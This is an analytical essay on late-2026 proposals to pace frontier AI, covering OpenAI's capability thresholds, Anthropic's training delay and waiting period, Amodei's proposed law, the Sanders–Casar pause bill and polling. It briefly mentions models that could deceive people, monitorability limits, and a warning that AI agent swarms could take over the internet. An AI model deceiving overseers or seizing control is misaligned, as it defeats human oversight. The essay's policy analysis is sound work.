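OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, co-written by its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become compared with people. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would concern monitorability, meaning how reliably people can see what a model is doing. Anews traces the idea to an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published eight days earlier.

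OpenAI wanted to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. A model that gives a probability of one in eight to each word that actually comes next has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI called perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and decided to publish its own progress on it.

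A company can measure perplexity cheaply and early in training, but the result depends on the text, so companies would have to agree on a test passage and keep it out of their training data. Companies also improve models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI therefore wanted to use perplexity alongside other tests. It did not propose a number for the first threshold, name anyone to enforce it or ask for a law. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

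Anthropic announced more immediate steps. Constantin reports that it had delayed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would use the time to protect the models from theft and improve their alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. It was also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. After training any model that advanced the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable.

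The 14-day waiting period may matter more than the six-week training delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would typically delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers would keep working on better methods in the meantime. He estimated that if Anthropic kept to the waiting period throughout the time when AI speeds up its own development, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later.

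These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thought the first was slightly too low. He also favours a pause, so he may be inclined to see smaller measures as inadequate. But six weeks also looks short by Amodei's figures. In September he had written that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about 12% of one year. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it had the year before.

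Amodei also asked Congress for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
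- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, except for safety work. A regulator could lengthen the wait.
- Regulators would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Lifland thought a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He wanted a longer wait. He also preferred a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Regulators could apply such a cap without first agreeing on how dangerous a particular model is.

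The company proposals and the Sanders–Casar bill all make progress conditional on safety. If nobody could agree on the conditions, the bill would continue the pause, while OpenAI's proposal would let companies keep building until they had agreed on a first threshold. Amodei's essay did not propose values for his thresholds either. His waiting period could start sooner because it requires less judgement, though regulators would still have to decide when a model was "significantly" more capable.

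### Who can check, and what happens after a breach

| Offer | Role | Who can check it | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Instead of a limit | Mostly the companies | No set penalty |
| OpenAI's 20% pledge, 2023 | Instead of a limit | OpenAI | No set penalty |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | Condition for starting a halt | Mostly Anthropic | No set penalty; Anthropic weakened it in 2026 |
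| White House Accord, September 2026 | Instead of a limit | External auditors | No legal penalty |
| OpenAI's capability limits, November 2026 | Condition for going further | Not settled | Not settled |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait, November 2026 | A small limit in itself | Anthropic and perhaps embedded evaluators | No set penalty |
| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | Condition for going further | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Regulators could block a model |
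| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Condition for ending a halt | A new federal department | Fines, a ten-year industry ban or up to 20 years in prison |

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by a programmer, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see training begin in January. It added that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. If so, Anthropic did not invent the delay for the essay, since a false statement to investors would carry legal risks, but the delay was older than the headlines suggested.

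Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. METR had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, so outsiders can evidently learn a good deal when a company gives them access. But Zvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies had not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. AI evaluators depend for now on the company's permission, whereas a bank supervisor can rely on the law if the bank refuses to show her something.

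### What might buy votes for a law

Nobody seems to have offered a safety programme in exchange for an AI pause, the way Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs underground tests. The trades under discussion concern laws milder than a pause.

One possible concession to AI companies is "preemption", under which a federal law would override state laws on AI. Companies want to avoid 50 sets of rules, so some might accept federal safety requirements in return. Amodei opposed most preemption and wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. The bill might protect people better if it conceded less to industry, but Republican votes might be harder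 to win.

Amodei also wanted to combine domestic rules with tighter controls on advanced chip sales to China. For a legislator who fears that a slower United States will lose its lead, those controls work rather like the test-ban safeguards. But in November, House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. If the restrictions pass separately, legislators will have less reason to accept limits on American companies to get them, just as senators in 1999 could expect to keep their laboratories without the test ban.

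### Are the companies trying to avoid a limit?

The main evidence for this suspicion is that companies have made many promises that cost them little, and weakened promises to stop when these might have become expensive. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released new products on 22 September and 9 November, between Amodei's two essays. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay, 11 days after they started trading. Funds that track a major share index also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the essay, but it does suggest that they did not expect the delay to cost much.

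Anthropic has given up some revenue by holding back models, though, and both companies have asked for rules that would bind themselves. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would not usually ask for the government to have the power to block its products. It might do so if it expected a law anyway and wanted one it could accept. After an election in which Democrats won Congress, a 60-day wait could look better than an indefinite pause. The company might also hope, like some polluters, that strict standards would hurt its rivals more.

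The companies reply that safety research needs powerful models. Amodei (2023) told a Senate committee that "the danger and the solution to the danger are often coupled", and that being at the frontier therefore helped Anthropic develop safety techniques. In his September 2026 essay he added that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not deceive people or act in the world in any coherent way. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

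That objection was reasonable in 2023 but is much weaker now. In the same essay, Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. If that is true, researchers have plenty to study for at least a few years without building anything more powerful.

Amodei has other reasons for calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Zvi wanted him to say whether he would support a pause that included every country. His answer would show whether the dispute is mainly about China or whether he would still oppose a pause if China agreed to one.

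The United States may lose less of its lead by slowing down than Amodei fears. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are about six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. An American slowdown would leave them with less to copy. Lifland is less optimistic because he thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than any American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to reach a deal with China. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as the race allowed.

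Another argument is that careful companies need shared rules. OpenAI said that its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it had to make safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed similar standards. This is a strong argument against relying on one company's voluntary restraint. It also supports a law such as the Sanders–Casar bill, which would bind every American developer at once. Casar said that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

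### Opposition to data centres

Many Americans dislike AI data centres, but not always because they fear AI. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributes much of the backlash to higher electricity bills, noise and other local effects. Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Gallup found 70% of Americans opposed building data centres in their area, and that voters in November passed 46 of 47 local measures restricting them.

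Trump responded to complaints about the cost by asking technology companies, utilities and state governors to sign a "ratepayer protection pledge" and ordering data centres to pay energy dividends to local communities. These measures did not prevent the local defeats, though they might work better once people see the money on their bills. They would not address the danger that Sanders describes.

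Sanders sometimes treats the two complaints as one. He first proposed a moratorium on data centres, then cited the local votes when he argued for pausing advanced AI. The complaints are somewhat connected, because companies need data centres to train larger models. But a company can often build elsewhere, as Nixon did when he moved the missile defence bases away from the suburbs. Quieter buildings with their own power plants would also satisfy many residents, and in either case the company could still train the same models.

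### Did the demand for a pause fall?

Very few of the polls that politicians and journalists cite ask about a pause.

| Date | Pollster | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Rethink Priorities | They supported a pause on some kinds of AI development | 51% |
| Autumn 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever | 64% |
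| 2026 | Politico | There is at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| 2026 | Poll cited by Sanders | Congress is not doing enough to regulate AI | 81% |
| 2026 | Gallup | They opposed data centres in their area | 70% |
| November 2026 | NBC exit poll | AI and data centres weighed heavily on their vote | More than half |

Only the first two rows come close to measuring support for a halt. Their questions differed, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for one of the answers, so the gap between 51% and 64% is not good evidence of a trend. People who fear AI may want better tests rather than a pause. The NBC poll combined AI with data centres, so it can't show how many people were voting about either.

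Demand for a pause has grown in Congress since 2023, when no legislator had introduced anything like the Sanders–Casar bill. Both versions of the bill went to committee, so there is no vote to compare with the House votes on the nuclear freeze. Many legislators prefer milder measures. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members from both parties, wants to curb the dangers of AI without giving up American leadership.

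The companies' offers therefore have not ended the demand for a pause, but they may have encouraged some people to settle for regulation. Amodei's word "pacing" could encourage this too, because it lets a company use the language of people who want to slow down while it continues to train new models. Co-optation can work this way. Even so, Amodei is asking for much more regulation than Congress has passed.

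His warnings may also have strengthened the demand. In September he wrote that a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. In the campaign model, a warning like that makes a limit worth more to its supporters. Elected officials can also quote such warnings. Sanders cited Amodei and Elon Musk alongside independent scientists when he called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor on 2 December, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*.

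But Sanders also cited disruptions to air travel and banking, an outage of an internal system at the National Security Agency, and a British report of more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Such incidents could have increased the demand for a pause even if the companies had offered nothing. The proposals of 30 November were also only two days old, too recent for their effect on public opinion to be clear.

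They did not reassure Sanders. He said that critics who called him an alarmist were asking people to trust "the decency, the honesty, of the multibillionaires" who own the AI companies. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), a sympathetic report of the speech, said that Anthropic was "halting development of its most advanced AI models". Anthropic had only delayed a training run, but readers who believed the report might think part of their demand had been met. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January, when Anthropic expects to start training.
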